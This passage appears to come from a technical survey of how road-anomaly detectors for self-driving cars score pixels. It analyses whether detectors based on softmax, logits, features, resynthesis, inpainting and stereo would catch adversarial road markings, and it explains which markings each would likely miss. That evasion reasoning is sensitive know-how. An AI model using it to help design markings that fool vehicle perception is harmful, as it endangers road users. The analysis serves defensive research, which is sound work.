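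In the final case, a 36 m dirty road patch covering about 350,000 pixels replaces the stain and again gets the higher score. AuPRC falls to 0.003 and FPR95 rises to 44%, even though scoring the patch this high would be an excellent result for a defence against adversarial markings. The component F1 stays at 0.67 because the patch still counts as one false alarm. The benchmarks pool pixels over the whole dataset, so a single such image would have a smaller effect on the final score.

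AUROC, for which chance is 50%, can be high even when a detector is nearly useless. *Relative Energy Learning for LiDAR Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) repeats the baseline results for the validation part of *Spotting the Unexpected*. The better of the two baselines without auxiliary anomaly data, an ensemble of networks, reached an AUROC of 90.93% but an AP of only 6.94%, with an FPR95 of 37.34%. Anomalous points are so rare that even a modest false-alarm rate produces far more false alarms than correct detections.

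### Scores in 2021 and today

Chan and colleagues published the first results for their benchmark in 2021. The table shows four of the methods they tested. The *Lost and Found* column uses the original test images, except those where the obstacle was a person or a bicycle.

| Method | Basis of the score | RoadAnomaly21, AuPRC | Lost and Found, AuPRC | RoadObstacle21, AuPRC | RoadObstacle21, component F1 |
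|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax | Low top probability | 28.0 | 30.1 | 15.7 | 6.9 |
| Learned embedding density | Rare internal features | 37.5 | 61.7 | 0.8 | 2.4 |
| Road inpainting | Difference from a repainted road | Not tested | 83.0 | 52.6 | 40.2 |
| Maximised entropy | Uncertainty, after training with stand-in anomalies | 85.5 | 77.9 | 85.1 | 54.2 |

Maximum softmax, the simple score from the cardboard box example, did poorly on all three datasets. Its result of 28.0 on RoadAnomaly21 is only about twice what random scores would achieve. Maximised entropy did far better, with an FPR95 of 0.8% on RoadObstacle21, compared with 16.6% for maximum softmax. Maximised entropy's lower component F1 reflects the trouble all the methods had with small objects.

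Learned embedding density measures how unusual the network's internal features are compared with those in the training data. Its results are the most relevant to markings, with AuPRC falling from 61.7 on *Lost and Found* to 0.8 on RoadObstacle21. The roads in *Lost and Found* look much like those in Cityscapes, but RoadObstacle21 has gravel, bricks and cracks, and Chan and colleagues attribute the drop to this change of surroundings. The method ranked last of eleven on RoadObstacle21, although a detector that responds strongly to unfamiliar asphalt might be a promising choice for finding adversarial markings.

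Scores have since risen a great deal. Wizwand, a website that collects published results, lists a best AP of 95.29 on the RoadObstacle21 test set and 93.75 on RoadAnomaly21. Another Wizwand page lists 94.2 for the obstacle track and 96.3 for the anomaly track. These figures are only a rough guide to the current record, because they differ between the pages and neither page includes method names or dates. They suggest that the best detectors now separate objects from road almost perfectly when scored by pixel. Progress looks slower when detectors are scored by region, as Wizwand's best sIoU for RoadObstacle21 is 61.4, compared with 57.6 for road inpainting in 2021.

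A detector with an AuPRC of 95 on RoadObstacle21 ranks toys and tree stumps as more anomalous than nearly all the cracks, leaves and wet patches in the images. It could get that score if it ignored every flat pattern on the road, or if it flagged a kind of pattern that the images don't contain.

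## How do detectors score a pixel from the segmentation network itself?

Many detectors compute a pixel's anomaly score from numbers the segmentation network already produces when it labels the image. The formula for this score shows better than a benchmark score how a detector would treat a flat marking, because two detectors with the same benchmark score can treat the marking in opposite ways. In the formulas below, z_k is a pixel's logit for class k, p_k is its softmax probability for that class, and K is the number of classes. Some papers instead define a confidence score that is high for familiar content, so a few formulas here add a minus sign to turn it into an anomaly score.

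### Scores from probabilities

The score in the cardboard box example was

s = 1 − max_k p_k.

Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, proposed the maximum softmax probability as a simple score for detecting both wrong answers and unfamiliar inputs. They also warned against reading it as a true confidence. Their handwritten-digit classifier gave random noise an average maximum probability of 91%. The score still separated noise from digits fairly well, with an AUROC of 90%, because most real digits got a higher probability. A useful threshold therefore has to be based on the scores the network gives ordinary roads.

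Entropy uses all the probabilities instead of only the highest:

s = −Σ_k p_k log p_k.

Entropy is zero when one class has all the probability and reaches its maximum, log K, when all K classes are equally likely. It often behaves like the top probability. Hendrycks and Gimpel also tried the divergence of the probabilities from a uniform distribution, which is closely related to entropy, and its results were highly correlated with those of the top probability.

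High entropy can have two causes, which Shoeb and colleagues separate as

H[Y | x, D] = I[Y; θ | x, D] + E[H[Y | x, θ]].

The left side is the total uncertainty about the label Y of a pixel in image x, after training on data D. The first term on the right measures how much plausible versions of the network, with different weights θ, disagree, and is high for unfamiliar content. The second term is the ambiguity that remains for any given set of weights, for example on a worn kerb that could be road or sidewalk. A single network produces only one set of probabilities, so its entropy can't distinguish a strange marking from a worn kerb.

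Both scores depend only on the gaps between logits, because adding the same number to every logit leaves the softmax probabilities unchanged. Suppose the network gives plain asphalt a "road" probability of 0.99 and the threshold is 0.3. To cross the threshold, a marking must lower that probability below 0.70, which cuts the log-odds of "road" against all other classes from 4.6 to below 0.85. One other class, or several together, must then have a probability above 0.30.

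A marking that makes the network confidently wrong gets a low anomaly score. If the network labels a colourful square "sidewalk" with probability 0.99, the score is 0.01, the same as for plain asphalt. Computing the score from the lane detector's output instead would not help much, because a false lane line reported with high confidence also gets a low score.

### Scores from raw logits

The maximum logit skips the softmax step:

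s = −max_k z_k.

*Scaling Out-of-Distribution Detection for Real-World Settings* (Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues, 2019) proposed the maximum logit for classifiers with many similar classes. Such a classifier may split the probability among several similar classes, so a familiar object gets a low top probability only because its exact class is hard to determine. In tests on whole photographs, the maximum logit raised the mean AUROC from 76.0% to 85.8% for a classifier of 365 scene types. The difference was 0.14 percentage points for CIFAR10, whose ten classes are easy to tell apart.

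Some classes usually have larger logits than others, and *Standardized Max Logits* (2021) corrects for this with

s = −(max_k z_k − μ_c) / σ_c,

where c is the predicted class. The values μ_c and σ_c are the mean and standard deviation of the top logit over the training pixels that the network assigns to c. A top logit of 3 may then be suspiciously low for "road" but normal for "pole". According to Zhao and colleagues, the method also suppresses scores along the boundaries between predicted classes and smooths the resulting map. Smoothing could weaken the response to a false lane line 10 cm wide, since it averages the line with the asphalt on either side.

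The energy score combines all the logits:

E = −log Σ_k exp(z_k).

It is low for familiar content and rises as the logits fall. *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection* (2020) derives its relation to the top probability, which in this notation is

log(max_k p_k) = max_k z_k + E.

Softmax in effect subtracts the largest logit from the others, which discards how large the logits were. In the paper's example, a familiar image and an unfamiliar one have nearly the same top probability (1.0 and 0.99) but different energies (−11.19 and −7.11).

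An invented example with three classes (road, sidewalk and car, in that order) shows how the scores differ. In the example, the top logit for "road" has a mean of 6 and a standard deviation of 1, which the standardised score uses.

| Anomaly score | Logits (6, 1, 0) | Logits (3, −2, −3) | Logits (2.0, 1.8, 1.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 − top probability | 0.009 | 0.009 | 0.588 |
| Entropy (maximum 1.099) | 0.057 | 0.057 | 1.079 |
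| Maximum logit, negated | −6 | −3 | −2 |
| Standardised maximum logit, negated | 0 | 3 | 4 |
| Energy | −6.01 | −3.01 | −2.89 |

A well-made false lane line could produce the logits (6, 1, 0). The network then classifies it as "road" with the same confidence as a real line, so every anomaly score is low.

A dirty road patch might produce logits of (3, −2, −3). The stains weaken the evidence for "road", but they don't look like a sidewalk or a car, so the evidence for those classes falls by the same amount. The probabilities are identical to those of the first pixel, so only the three scores that use raw logits change.

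A colourful square that fits no class well might plausibly produce the logits (2.0, 1.8, 1.5). All five scores are high for these logits, but they might also be high for the worn kerb. These pairings of markings and logits are guesses, because the logits depend on the network.

Scores based on raw logits can also miss markings. Suppose a marking looks equally like road and sidewalk, with logits of (6, 6, 0). The top probability drops to 0.50, which a softmax threshold of 0.3 would catch. But the maximum logit is unchanged, and the energy falls to −6.69, so the marking appears even more normal than plain asphalt. To raise the maximum logit score, a marking has to lower the winning class's logit without raising another class's logit to the same level. To raise the energy, it has to lower the sum of exp(z_k). Some logits can still rise, as those for sidewalk and car do with the colourful square,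 provided they add less to the sum than the drop in the road logit removes.

Shoeb and colleagues compared two of these scores on the same network. The maximum logit did much better than entropy on *Lost and Found*, with an AuPRC of 60.2 against 36.9, but the two tied on RoadObstacle21.

### Distance and density in feature space

A network computes its logits from internal features, a long list of numbers for each location in the image. The last layer can map very different features to the same confident label, so an anomaly score based on the features may be high even when the network labels a pixel as road with high confidence. Feature-based scores are therefore promising for detecting markings that leave the output unchanged.

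The Mahalanobis score fits a Gaussian distribution to the training features of each class and measures the distance to the nearest one:

s = min_c √((f − μ_c)ᵀ Σ_c⁻¹ (f − μ_c)).

Here f is the pixel's feature vector, μ_c is the mean for class c and Σ_c is the covariance, which describes how that class's features vary. Zhao and colleagues point out that this method requires access to the training data, which a carmaker may not have if a supplier built the perception system.

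A single Gaussian may describe the "road" class poorly, because the class contains both dark asphalt and white paint. Suppose 5% of road pixels are paint, and one feature averages about 0 for asphalt and 10 for paint, with a standard deviation of 0.5 for each. A Gaussian fitted to all road pixels has a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 2.2. A stain with a value of 2 is then 0.7 standard deviations from the mean, while paint is 4.2 away, so the detector would flag real lane lines before the stain.

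Density models avoid this by learning a more flexible distribution p(f) and using

s = −log p(f).

In the example, a model that represents asphalt and paint as separate clusters would place the stain four standard deviations from the nearer one. The learned embedding density in the 2021 benchmark results is one such score. Shoeb and colleagues explain that it uses a normalizing flow, a network that learns a density by transforming a simple distribution step by step. They also describe a method that stores features from training images and measures the distance to the nearest ones.

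A well-known weakness of these scores is that a density model may flag rare but legitimate content from the training data along with unknown content. Shoeb and colleagues also cite image classification experiments in which density models assigned a higher likelihood to an unfamiliar dataset than to the training dataset.

A marking raises a feature-based score only if its features differ from those of all the asphalt, paint, shadows and repairs in the training images. The odd arrangement of stains in a dirty road patch might produce such features, but a straight white line probably would not, because the training images contain many such lines. Even a strange pattern may barely change the features if segmentation training has made the network discard differences between patches of road.

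### Training on pasted objects

None of the scores so far requires examples of anomalies. Outlier exposure adds some to the training, usually in these steps:

1. Take a street image from Cityscapes and a photograph from COCO, a large collection of everyday pictures with outlined objects.
2. Cut an object out of the COCO photograph and paste it into the street image.
3. Train the network to label the original street pixels as before and to be uncertain about the pasted ones.
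4. On new images, compute an ordinary score such as entropy or energy, which should now be higher for unknown objects.

Liu, Ding and colleagues, in *Residual Pattern Learning for Pixel-wise Out-of-Distribution Detection in Semantic Segmentation*, write the pasting step as

x_mixed = (1 − m) ⊙ x_street + m ⊙ x_object,

where the mask m is 1 on the object and 0 elsewhere. Every pixel with m = 0 counts as familiar.

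Maximised entropy, the best of the four 2021 methods on two of the three datasets, trains the network to give all classes equal probability on the outlier pixels. With 19 classes, each would ideally get 1/19, which gives an anomaly score of 0.95 under the first formula of this section. Liu and colleagues report that this method adds other pictures from COCO to the training set instead of pasting cut-outs. A second, smaller classifier then examines each flagged region and removes those it classifies as false alarms, so a marking would be detected only if this classifier also kept it.

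PEBAL, short for pixel-wise energy-biased abstention learning, gives the network an extra class for pixels that match none of the known classes. Zhao and colleagues explain that training raises the energy of pasted pixels, and that high energy makes the network more likely to choose the extra class. Other terms in the training objective favour consistent results across neighbouring anomalous pixels and keep the total number of flagged pixels small. Like the "other" class that Li and colleagues tested, the extra class might work for markings only if they share features with the training examples, which here are pasted objects.

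Retraining can make ordinary segmentation worse. In tests by Shoeb and colleagues, outlier exposure lowered the average overlap between predicted and true regions by about two percentage points. Residual Pattern Learning (RPL) avoids most of this loss by leaving the original network unchanged and training a small module beside it. The module reads the network's intermediate features and adds a correction before the final layer:

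ŷ = f_final(f_middle(h) + f_RPL(h)),

where h stands for the intermediate features. For street pixels, training keeps the corrected output close to the original one. For pasted pixels, the training objective contains

max(−E, 0),

which is positive while the energy E is below zero and disappears once it reaches zero. With the three classes of the earlier example, training would push a pasted pixel from a typical energy of −6 up to 0, for instance with logits of (−1.1, −1.1, −1.1).

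The vehicle then has two outputs, the original segmentation map and a separate anomaly map. Zhao and colleagues criticise this arrangement because the anomaly map may flag a region where the segmentation map shows no object. For an adversarial marking, this disagreement would be correct, because the surface is road and the anomaly map would add a warning about it.

### What a pasted object teaches about a flat pattern

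The outlier-exposure methods above train the network to distinguish street scenes from things taken from other photographs. Ordinary lane lines, oil stains, tar seams and shadows are all part of the street scenes, so the network learns to make confident predictions about them. A pasted suitcase or giraffe has a recognisable outline and the texture of an object. The training includes no examples of harmful patterns on asphalt, so the network may simply learn to flag objects rather than road surfaces.

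However, a pasted object is also a flat image that doesn't match its surroundings. Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues share Blum and colleagues' concern about traces of pasting in test images, and add wrong lighting and orientation as examples. Training images with pasted objects should contain the same cues. A network that has learned these cues might flag a vinyl sheet because of its hard edge or inconsistent shading, without having learned what a marking is. A marking with soft edges and the colours of the surrounding asphalt would have few of these cues, and a patch of real sunlight would have hardly any.

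Shoeb and colleagues note that researchers have hardly studied how the choice of pasted objects affects detection. They also doubt whether an object is still out-of-distribution once the network has trained on similar ones.

How a detector treats unfamiliar surfaces may matter as much as the choice of objects. Liu and colleagues found that PEBAL flags many ordinary pixels when the scene changes from a city to the countryside. To prevent this, they added a training step to RPL that pulls the features of familiar pixels together across different settings and pushes them away from those of the outliers. This reduces false alarms on unusual roads, but it might also make the detector less sensitive to a strange pattern on a familiar road.

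### Pixels that no mask claims

Most detectors described so far start from a network that classifies each pixel separately. Mask2Former, a newer type of segmentation network, first proposes whole regions and then classifies them. It has a fixed number of learned queries, for example 100. Query i produces a mask m_i, with a value between 0 and 1 for each pixel, and a set of class probabilities p_i. The support for class k at a given pixel is

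q_k = Σ_i p_i(k) · m_i.

Softmax forces the class probabilities at each pixel to add up to one, but these sums need not add up to one. If no mask covers a pixel, its sum can be close to zero for every class.

RbA, short for "rejected by all", uses this directly:

s = −Σ_k tanh(q_k).

Suppose the road query gives an asphalt pixel a mask value of 0.98 and classifies its region as road with probability 0.97. The support for "road" is 0.95 and the score is −0.74. If a marking reduced the mask value to 0.10 and no other query took over, the score would rise to −0.10. To raise the score this way, the marking has to lower the road mask value without looking like part of another known class.

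A stain is unlikely to do this, because the road query was trained on Cityscapes masks that count paint and dirt as part of the road.

Mask2Anomaly measures only the best-supported class, with a score that amounts to

s = 1 − max_k q_k.

The difference matters when two classes have support at the same pixel. If "road" and "sidewalk" each have a support of 0.5, the Mask2Anomaly score is 0.5, which is high. The RbA score is −0.92, lower than for the asphalt pixel, because the contributions from the two classes add up. Neither score flags a pixel that the network confidently assigns to the wrong class. Both would miss a false stretch of sidewalk, like the one in the tests by Shekhar and colleagues, if a mask network were fully confident in it.

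Mask2Anomaly also trains with pasted objects to widen the difference between known and unknown regions, and a final step filters out suspected false alarms. UNO, a related method, gives the network a separate class for the pasted objects. Its score is

s = P(pasted-object class) − max_{k ≤ K} p_k,

where the maximum covers only the known classes. A marking can raise this score in two ways, by resembling the pasted objects or by weakening the top known class. A false lane line does neither, and its score would be close to −1.

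Maskomaly needs no further training. Yan and Elger explain that it starts from a map of ones and lowers the value wherever a confident query covers a pixel:

S ← min(S, 1 − m_i · max_k p_i(k)).

It then combines this map with a second one built from four queries found to respond to anomalies. For the asphalt pixel above, the first map has a value of 0.05. Again, a marking can get a high anomaly score only if the road query misses it or one of the four other queries happens to respond to it.

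### Large pretrained models

Several recent methods add a model trained on far more than street scenes. Yan and Elger use CLIP, which learned to match images with text from 400 million examples from the internet. They found that one query, the 20th, follows the road. Their method fills in the outline of that query's mask and treats any gap inside it as a possible anomaly. CLIP then compares a crop of the gap with 19 descriptions, one for each Cityscapes class. If a description matches with a confidence above 0.8, the gap gets an anomaly score of 0.05. Otherwise, it gets 0.99.

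To be detected this way, a marking must thus meet two conditions. First, the road query's probability must fall below 0.5 across the marking, so that the road mask has a gap to examine. Second, the crop must not match any known class, including "road". A colourful square might meet both conditions, but a false lane line would probably fail the first, since the road mask normally covers paint. A patch that spans the whole road may split the road mask in two instead of leaving a gap, and then only the Maskomaly scores that the method retains elsewhere could reveal it.

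He, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-Language Feature Alignment for Road Anomaly Segmentation*, use CLIP's knowledge of language throughout the image. Their score is

s = 1 − max_k (0.7 · a_k + 0.2 · b_k + 0.1 · g_k).

For each class k, a_k is the mask network's confidence, b_k is the similarity between the pixel's features and a learned text description, and g_k is the similarity between the whole image and that description. Because g_k is the same for every pixel, it can't locate a marking. If a marking reduced the text similarity for "road" from 1 to 0 but left the mask confidence unchanged, the score would rise by only 0.2. He et al. designed the method partly to suppress false alarms on normal background, which they say includes the road surface. This helps with lost cargo, but a dirty road patch is the kind of unusual-looking road that the method should learn to accept.

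Speed is another concern. The method processes 6.7 images per second on a desktop graphics card. Dirty road patches took at most about 0.9 seconds on average to push the car out of its lane, so the method could process roughly six images in that time.

Other methods rely on the Segment Anything Model (SAM), which outlines an object when given a point or a box as a prompt. S2M, by Zhao and colleagues, turns a rough anomaly map into boxes and passes them to SAM. This gives cleaner outlines, but S2M can only outline a marking that is already in the anomaly map. The box-drawing component also learns from pasted objects, so it may miss a long, faint patch without a clear shape.

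*Segmenting Objectiveness and Task-awareness Unknown Region for Autonomous Driving* also builds on SAM and restricts the search to the road. One step multiplies the anomaly score by a road mask, which keeps the score where the segmentation network predicts road and sets it to zero elsewhere. If the network mistakes a marking for sidewalk, the marking may lose its score unless a clean-up step has restored that part of the mask. The method later combines the result with the unfiltered scores, so the signal is not necessarily lost, but the filter could still weaken the response when a marking has fooled the network.

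The most promising pretrained features for this purpose may be those of DINOv2, which learned from images without class labels. PixOOD, described by both surveys, leaves DINOv2 unchanged and never trains on anomalies. It models the variation within each known class, so it could in principle represent asphalt and paint as separate kinds of "road" instead of averaging them. UEM, another method that Shoeb and colleagues describe, can use the same features with a likelihood ratio,

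s = log p_outlier(f) − log p_known(f),

where p_outlier comes from stand-in objects. Here a marking has to look more like those objects than like the known classes, so a pattern that resembles neither could still get a low score. PixOOD has no stand-in objects to compare with, and a marking only has to differ from the road variations it has learned.

DINOv2 was not trained to give asphalt, stains and paint the same label, which is a reason to expect its features to preserve differences between them. The same property could produce false alarms on wet leaves and fresh tar. PixOOD's AuPRC of 88.9 on RoadObstacle21 suggests that it avoids such false alarms on most harmless surfaces, but does not show how it would score a dirty road patch.

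## How do detectors that rebuild the road or measure its height work?

Anomaly scores taken from a segmentation network stay low when the network confidently labels a marking "road". Some detectors avoid this problem by generating a picture of the road without anything unusual on it and comparing it with the camera image. Others use two cameras to detect anything that rises above the road surface. Comparing pictures could in principle reveal a marking because it is visible, but a marking has almost no height to measure.

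### Copying the road patch by patch

In 2015, Creusot and Munawar published an early detector that rebuilds the road, an autoencoder trained only on empty road. It should therefore rebuild road well and anything else badly, so the difference between its input and output serves as the anomaly score. *Road Anomaly Detection by Partial Image Reconstruction With Segmentation Coupling* (Vojir, 2021) reports that the method splits the image into small patches and passes each one through the network.

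Lis, Nakka and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting the Unexpected via Image Resynthesis*, reimplemented this detector to compare it with their own. Their version works on patches of 8 by 8 pixels and has a hidden layer of only 20 units. On *Lost and Found* images it picked out only the edges of obstacles, and it did much worse on roads whose textures differed from those in Cityscapes.

The autoencoder probably responds to edges because the patches are small. At the image size Lis and colleagues used, with a camera 1.2 m above the road, a patch 20 m ahead covers about 14 cm across the road and 2.3 m along it. At that size, the middle of a large box or broad stain is an evenly coloured patch, which the network can rebuild. On a dirty road patch, the autoencoder would most likely respond to the outline and the sharper edges of the stains. It might respond even more strongly to real lane lines.

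A more powerful autoencoder might not help. Lis and colleagues found that autoencoders tend to learn general image compression, so they return a slightly worse copy of whatever image they receive. A marking on the road would therefore appear in the copy too.

Munawar, Vinayavekhin and De Magistris (2017), in *Limiting the Reconstruction Capability of Generative Neural Network using Negative Learning*, tried to prevent this. They trained the network to rebuild desired inputs better and undesired inputs worse, and applied it to obstacle detection on real roads. In principle, the undesired inputs could include adversarial markings, but the network might then also lose the ability to rebuild ordinary paint.

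Munawar and Creusot took the opposite approach in another early design, described in *Structural Inpainting of Road Patches for Anomaly Detection*. They trained a network to fill in road patches with common features, such as lane markings and expansion joints, depending on the surroundings, so that these features don't count as anomalies. A false line in an implausible place might still stand out, because the network would not fill in a line there. But if the line continues beyond the patch, the part outside is a cue for the network to fill in a line.

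### Redrawing the scene from its labels

Lis and colleagues proposed rebuilding the whole scene from a description that leaves out unknown objects. Their method, image resynthesis, has three steps:

1. A segmentation network assigns a class to every pixel of the camera image.
2. A generator draws a realistic street scene from this label map alone.
3. A discrepancy network compares the drawn scene with the camera image, using the label map as a further input, and gives each pixel an anomaly score.

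If the segmentation network labels a cardboard box "road" with probability 0.97, the softmax score misses it. But the generator then draws asphalt where the box is, which doesn't match the camera image. If the network labels the box "car" instead, the generator draws something like a car, which doesn't match either.

The discrepancy network compares features that a pretrained image network extracts from both pictures at several scales, and it has to learn which differences matter. Simply subtracting one image from the other would not work, because a label map records where a car is but not its colour.

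Lis and colleagues trained the discrepancy network without any unknown objects. They took Cityscapes images with their correct label maps and gave randomly chosen objects a wrong class, such as "building" for a person. The generator drew the scene from the altered map, and the discrepancy network learned to mark the pixels of the altered objects.

This training changed only foreground objects. The road kept its correct label, so every difference between the real road and the generated one counted as harmless. There must have been many, because the "road" class covers both asphalt and paint, and the label map therefore doesn't show the generator where the lane lines are. The discrepancy network had to learn to ignore real lines that the generator left out or misplaced, along with shadows, tar seams and repairs.

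An adversarial marking that is correctly labeled "road" produces the same kind of difference. The generator draws ordinary road, so the line or stains in the camera image are missing from the drawing. A false lane line then looks like any other line the generator failed to draw, and a dirty road patch looks like a repair. The marking does show up in the comparison, but training encourages the network to ignore such differences.

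A marking that also fools the segmentation network may be easier to detect. If the label map contains a false stretch of sidewalk, the generator draws paving where the camera shows asphalt. The network that compares the two images was trained on similar label swaps, but not on road surfaces, and asphalt looks more like paving than a person looks like a building. Lis and colleagues also applied resynthesis to digital attacks that corrupt the label map of a whole image. They consider detecting these attacks easier than finding unexpected objects.

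Some of their examples suggest that the discrepancy network can respond to an odd appearance even when the class is known. It flagged an unusual fence and a dark sky because they looked unlike the training examples. The sky is the more relevant case because training never altered the labels of sky or road. A strange enough stretch of road might be flagged for the same reason, but a faintly stained one differs much less from the training images than a dark sky does.

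The method can also miss real objects that resemble the class they are assigned. For example, it missed animals labelled as people and a load of hay labelled as vegetation.

### Adding uncertainty to the comparison

Di Biase, Blum and colleagues (2021) extended image resynthesis with a method called SynBoost in *Pixel-wise Anomaly Detection in Complex Driving Scenes*. They observe that a segmentation network may give an unknown object a single wrong class, split it into several classes, or merge it with the background. Resynthesis struggles when the object is split, because the generator can't draw anything sensible from jumbled labels. The network's uncertainty is usually high in such places, so it complements the information from resynthesis.

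SynBoost gives the comparison network three additional maps. One is the entropy of the class probabilities. Another, the softmax distance, is

D = 1 − p₁ + p₂,

where p₁ and p₂ are the two highest class probabilities at a pixel. It approaches 1 when two classes are almost equally likely. The last map measures the perceptual difference between the camera image x and the generated image r:

V(x, r) = Σ_i (1/M_i) · ‖F_i(x) − F_i(r)‖₁.

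Here F_i stands for the features from layer i of a pretrained image network, and M_i is the number of elements in that layer.

If the segmentation network labels a dirty road patch "road" with probability 0.99, D is at most 0.02 and the entropy is also close to zero, so only V can be high there. Unlike the comparison network, V involves no training on which differences are harmless. SynBoost's final score is a weighted average of the comparison network's output and the three maps, so a marking can raise the score directly through V, which the original method doesn't allow. But real lane lines and shadows can also raise V, so a weight large enough to reveal a faint marking might cause many false alarms.

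Di Biase and colleagues also added training examples from the void regions of Cityscapes, paired with the labels the segmentation network predicted there. If these regions included surfaces from Cityscapes' flat "ground" class, the comparison network may have learned to flag some unfamiliar surfaces. Those surfaces would still be poor examples of a pattern in the middle of a traffic lane.

The additions greatly improved the detection of objects. On the hidden test images of Fishyscapes Lost & Found, SynBoost reached an AP of 43.2, compared with 5.7 for a version of resynthesis that used the same segmentation network and generator. FPR95 fell from 48.1% to 15.8%. On RoadObstacle21, Chan and colleagues measured an AuPRC of 70.3 for SynBoost and 37.2 for the original resynthesis method. They consider the discrepancy network the limiting part of such methods. This network also largely determines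 whether a marking counts as an anomaly.

SynBoost's common failures include objects that blend well with the background, as a dirty road patch is meant to do. The full version also takes about 1.5 seconds per image on a 2017 graphics card, longer than dirty road patches took on average to push the car out of its lane. A lighter version takes 0.175 seconds, but its AP on the Fishyscapes Lost & Found validation images is 36.0, compared with 55.1 for the full version. Newer hardware would make both versions faster.

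### Erasing the road and filling it in

Resynthesis draws roads that resemble those in its training data, which causes problems on gravel or brick. *Detecting Road Obstacles by Erasing Them* instead takes the texture from the road in the image. A segmentation network first marks the drivable area, which includes road, sidewalk and any region they completely enclose. The method then deletes the drivable pixels in a 200-by-200-pixel square, and an inpainting network fills the hole using the surrounding 400-by-400-pixel area. The inpainting network was trained on general photographs of places, with no extra training on roads.

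The square moves across the road in overlapping steps, so that at least one position is likely to cover an obstacle completely. If a hole covers only part of an obstacle, the inpainting network may recreate the missing part. With the 70% overlap used in the paper, each pixel in the middle of the road is filled in about eleven times. The method averages the results with weights proportional to

1 − (2/s) · max(|u − u_j|, |v − v_j|),

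where s is the width of the square, (u, v) is the pixel and (u_j, v_j) is the centre of the square. Pixels near the centre of a hole therefore count more than pixels near its edge.

Even on an empty road, the filled-in picture never matches the original exactly. The paper attributes this partly to road markings and fine texture, and again uses a discrepancy network to separate important differences from harmless ones. The network is trained on Cityscapes images with people, vehicles, traffic lights and traffic signs pasted onto the road as small obstacles. It learns to mark the pasted objects and ignore other differences, including lane lines that the inpainting has erased or distorted.

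The sharp edges of the pasted objects made the network too sensitive to fine detail, which led to false alarms on rough roads. To reduce these, the researchers blurred the training images and added noise at two scales, which imitates a rougher surface. They also blurred the test images. Without the noise, AP on their own daylight images fell from 84.7 to 77.7, and FPR95 rose from 2.3% to 14.8%. The blur and noise could also make the network less sensitive to the faint stains of a dirty road patch.

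Other variants show which parts of the method do most of the work:

| Variant | AP on the daylight images | FPR95 |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 84.7 | 2.3% |
| Two copies of the camera image, no inpainting | 81.9 | 2.8% |
| Resynthesis instead of inpainting | 69.9 | 8.4% |
| Plain colour difference, no discrepancy network | 15.3 | 40.2% |

The discrepancy network does almost as well when it receives the camera image twice and has nothing to compare, so most of its performance must come from what it has learned about roads and pasted objects. This is discouraging for detecting markings, because a marking would reliably show up only in the difference between the camera image and the rebuilt road. The plain colour difference would respond to markings, but it also responds to so much else that it is nearly useless on these images.

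Whether inpainting removes a marking also depends on the marking's size and shape. A dirty road patch is 5.4 m wide, or about 1,000 pixels at a distance of 12 m with the *Lost and Found* camera. Most of the area around a hole in the middle of the patch would also be stained, so the inpainting network might fill the hole with more stains. In one of the paper's illustrations, the shadows of trees are reproduced in this way. Long painted lines and strips of sunlight may also be reproduced, since they continue on both sides of the hole.

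A colourful square is a better candidate. A square one metre wide and 15 m ahead covers about 150 by 12 pixels, so a single hole can remove it completely. The filled-in picture would show asphalt instead of bright colours. The discrepancy network's training also included pasted traffic signs, which are flat, colourful and hard-edged, though they look less foreshortened than a square lying on the road.

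The marking must also stay inside the drivable area to raise an alarm, because the method sets all scores outside that area to zero. A marking that the segmentation network labelled "sidewalk" would stay inside, since sidewalk counts as drivable. But if a marking spanned the whole road and the network labelled it "wall", the region might not be enclosed by road, in which case the detector would ignore it. That would be a different kind of failure, because the car would have no drivable path through the marking.

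### Measuring height with two cameras

Pinggera and colleagues looked for obstacles by their shape instead of their appearance. Their two cameras are a distance B = 0.21 m apart and have a focal length of f = 2,300 pixels. A point at distance Z appears at slightly different horizontal positions in the two images. This shift, the disparity, is

d = fB / Z,

so nearer points shift more.

Suppose the cameras look straight ahead from a height H above a flat road, and a box of height h stands at distance Z. The top of the box appears f(H − h)/Z rows below the horizon. Without the box, the same pixel would show a piece of road farther away, at distance

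Z′ = ZH / (H − h).

The expected disparity of the road at that pixel is therefore

fB / Z′ = fB(H − h) / (ZH).

Subtracting this from the disparity of the box gives

Δd = fB/Z − fB(H − h)/(ZH) = fBh / (ZH).

The difference grows in proportion to the object's height and shrinks with distance. Pinggera and colleagues do not give their camera height, so the following values assume H = 1.2 m.

| Object | Height | Difference at 20 m | Difference at 40 m |
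|---|---|---|---|
| Cardboard box | 50 cm | 10.1 pixels | 5.0 pixels |
| Small box | 10 cm | 2.0 pixels | 1.0 pixel |
| Lowest obstacle scored in *Lost and Found* | 5 cm | 1.0 pixel | 0.5 pixels |
| Thick sticker | 2 mm | 0.04 pixels | 0.02 pixels |
| Paint or sunlight | Almost none | About 0 | About 0 |

*Detecting Unexpected Obstacles for Self-Driving Cars* (Ramos, Gehrig and colleagues, 2016) assumes a disparity variance of 1.0 in pixel units, or a typical error of one pixel. At 20 m, the thick sticker changes the disparity by only 1/25 of a pixel. The change reaches one pixel only when the sticker is 0.8 m from the camera, and by then the car has practically driven onto it. Height therefore can't reveal paint, light or a thin sticker, even with a somewhat better camera.

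Pinggera and colleagues do not measure each pixel's height separately. For every small image patch, their method fits one plane that is close to horizontal and one that is close to upright. Each plane predicts how the patch from the left image should look in the right image, and the errors in that prediction determine how likely the plane is. The method reports an obstacle if

ln p(I | upright) − ln p(I | horizontal) > ln γ,

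where I stands for the two images and γ is a threshold. Because each patch has its own planes, the method also works on roads that bend or dip. It detects objects as low as 5 cm at a distance of 20 m with few false alarms.

On a marking, the horizontal plane explains both images well, so the correct result is free road. The method decides only where a patch has enough texture. Stains and stripes add texture to smooth asphalt, so a marking might make the method more certain that the road is flat.

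Ramos and colleagues show one exception, in which the stereo method reported a false obstacle because of a horizontal shadow and a slight misalignment of the cameras. A horizontal edge looks much the same all along its length, so a sideways shift is hard to measure. A bright stripe across the road could cause a similar error, but the false alarm would depend on a measurement fault that engineers would try to remove.

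### Unusual but flat

Some production cars also use stereo cameras. Ohgushi (2020), in *Road Obstacle Detection Method Based on an Autoencoder with Semantic*, names Subaru's EyeSight as a stereo camera system that reliably detects large obstacles. A car with such cameras could combine height measurements with an appearance detector to look for regions that seem unusual but lie flat on the road. A colourful square, and perhaps a dirty road patch, would fit this description much better than lost cargo.

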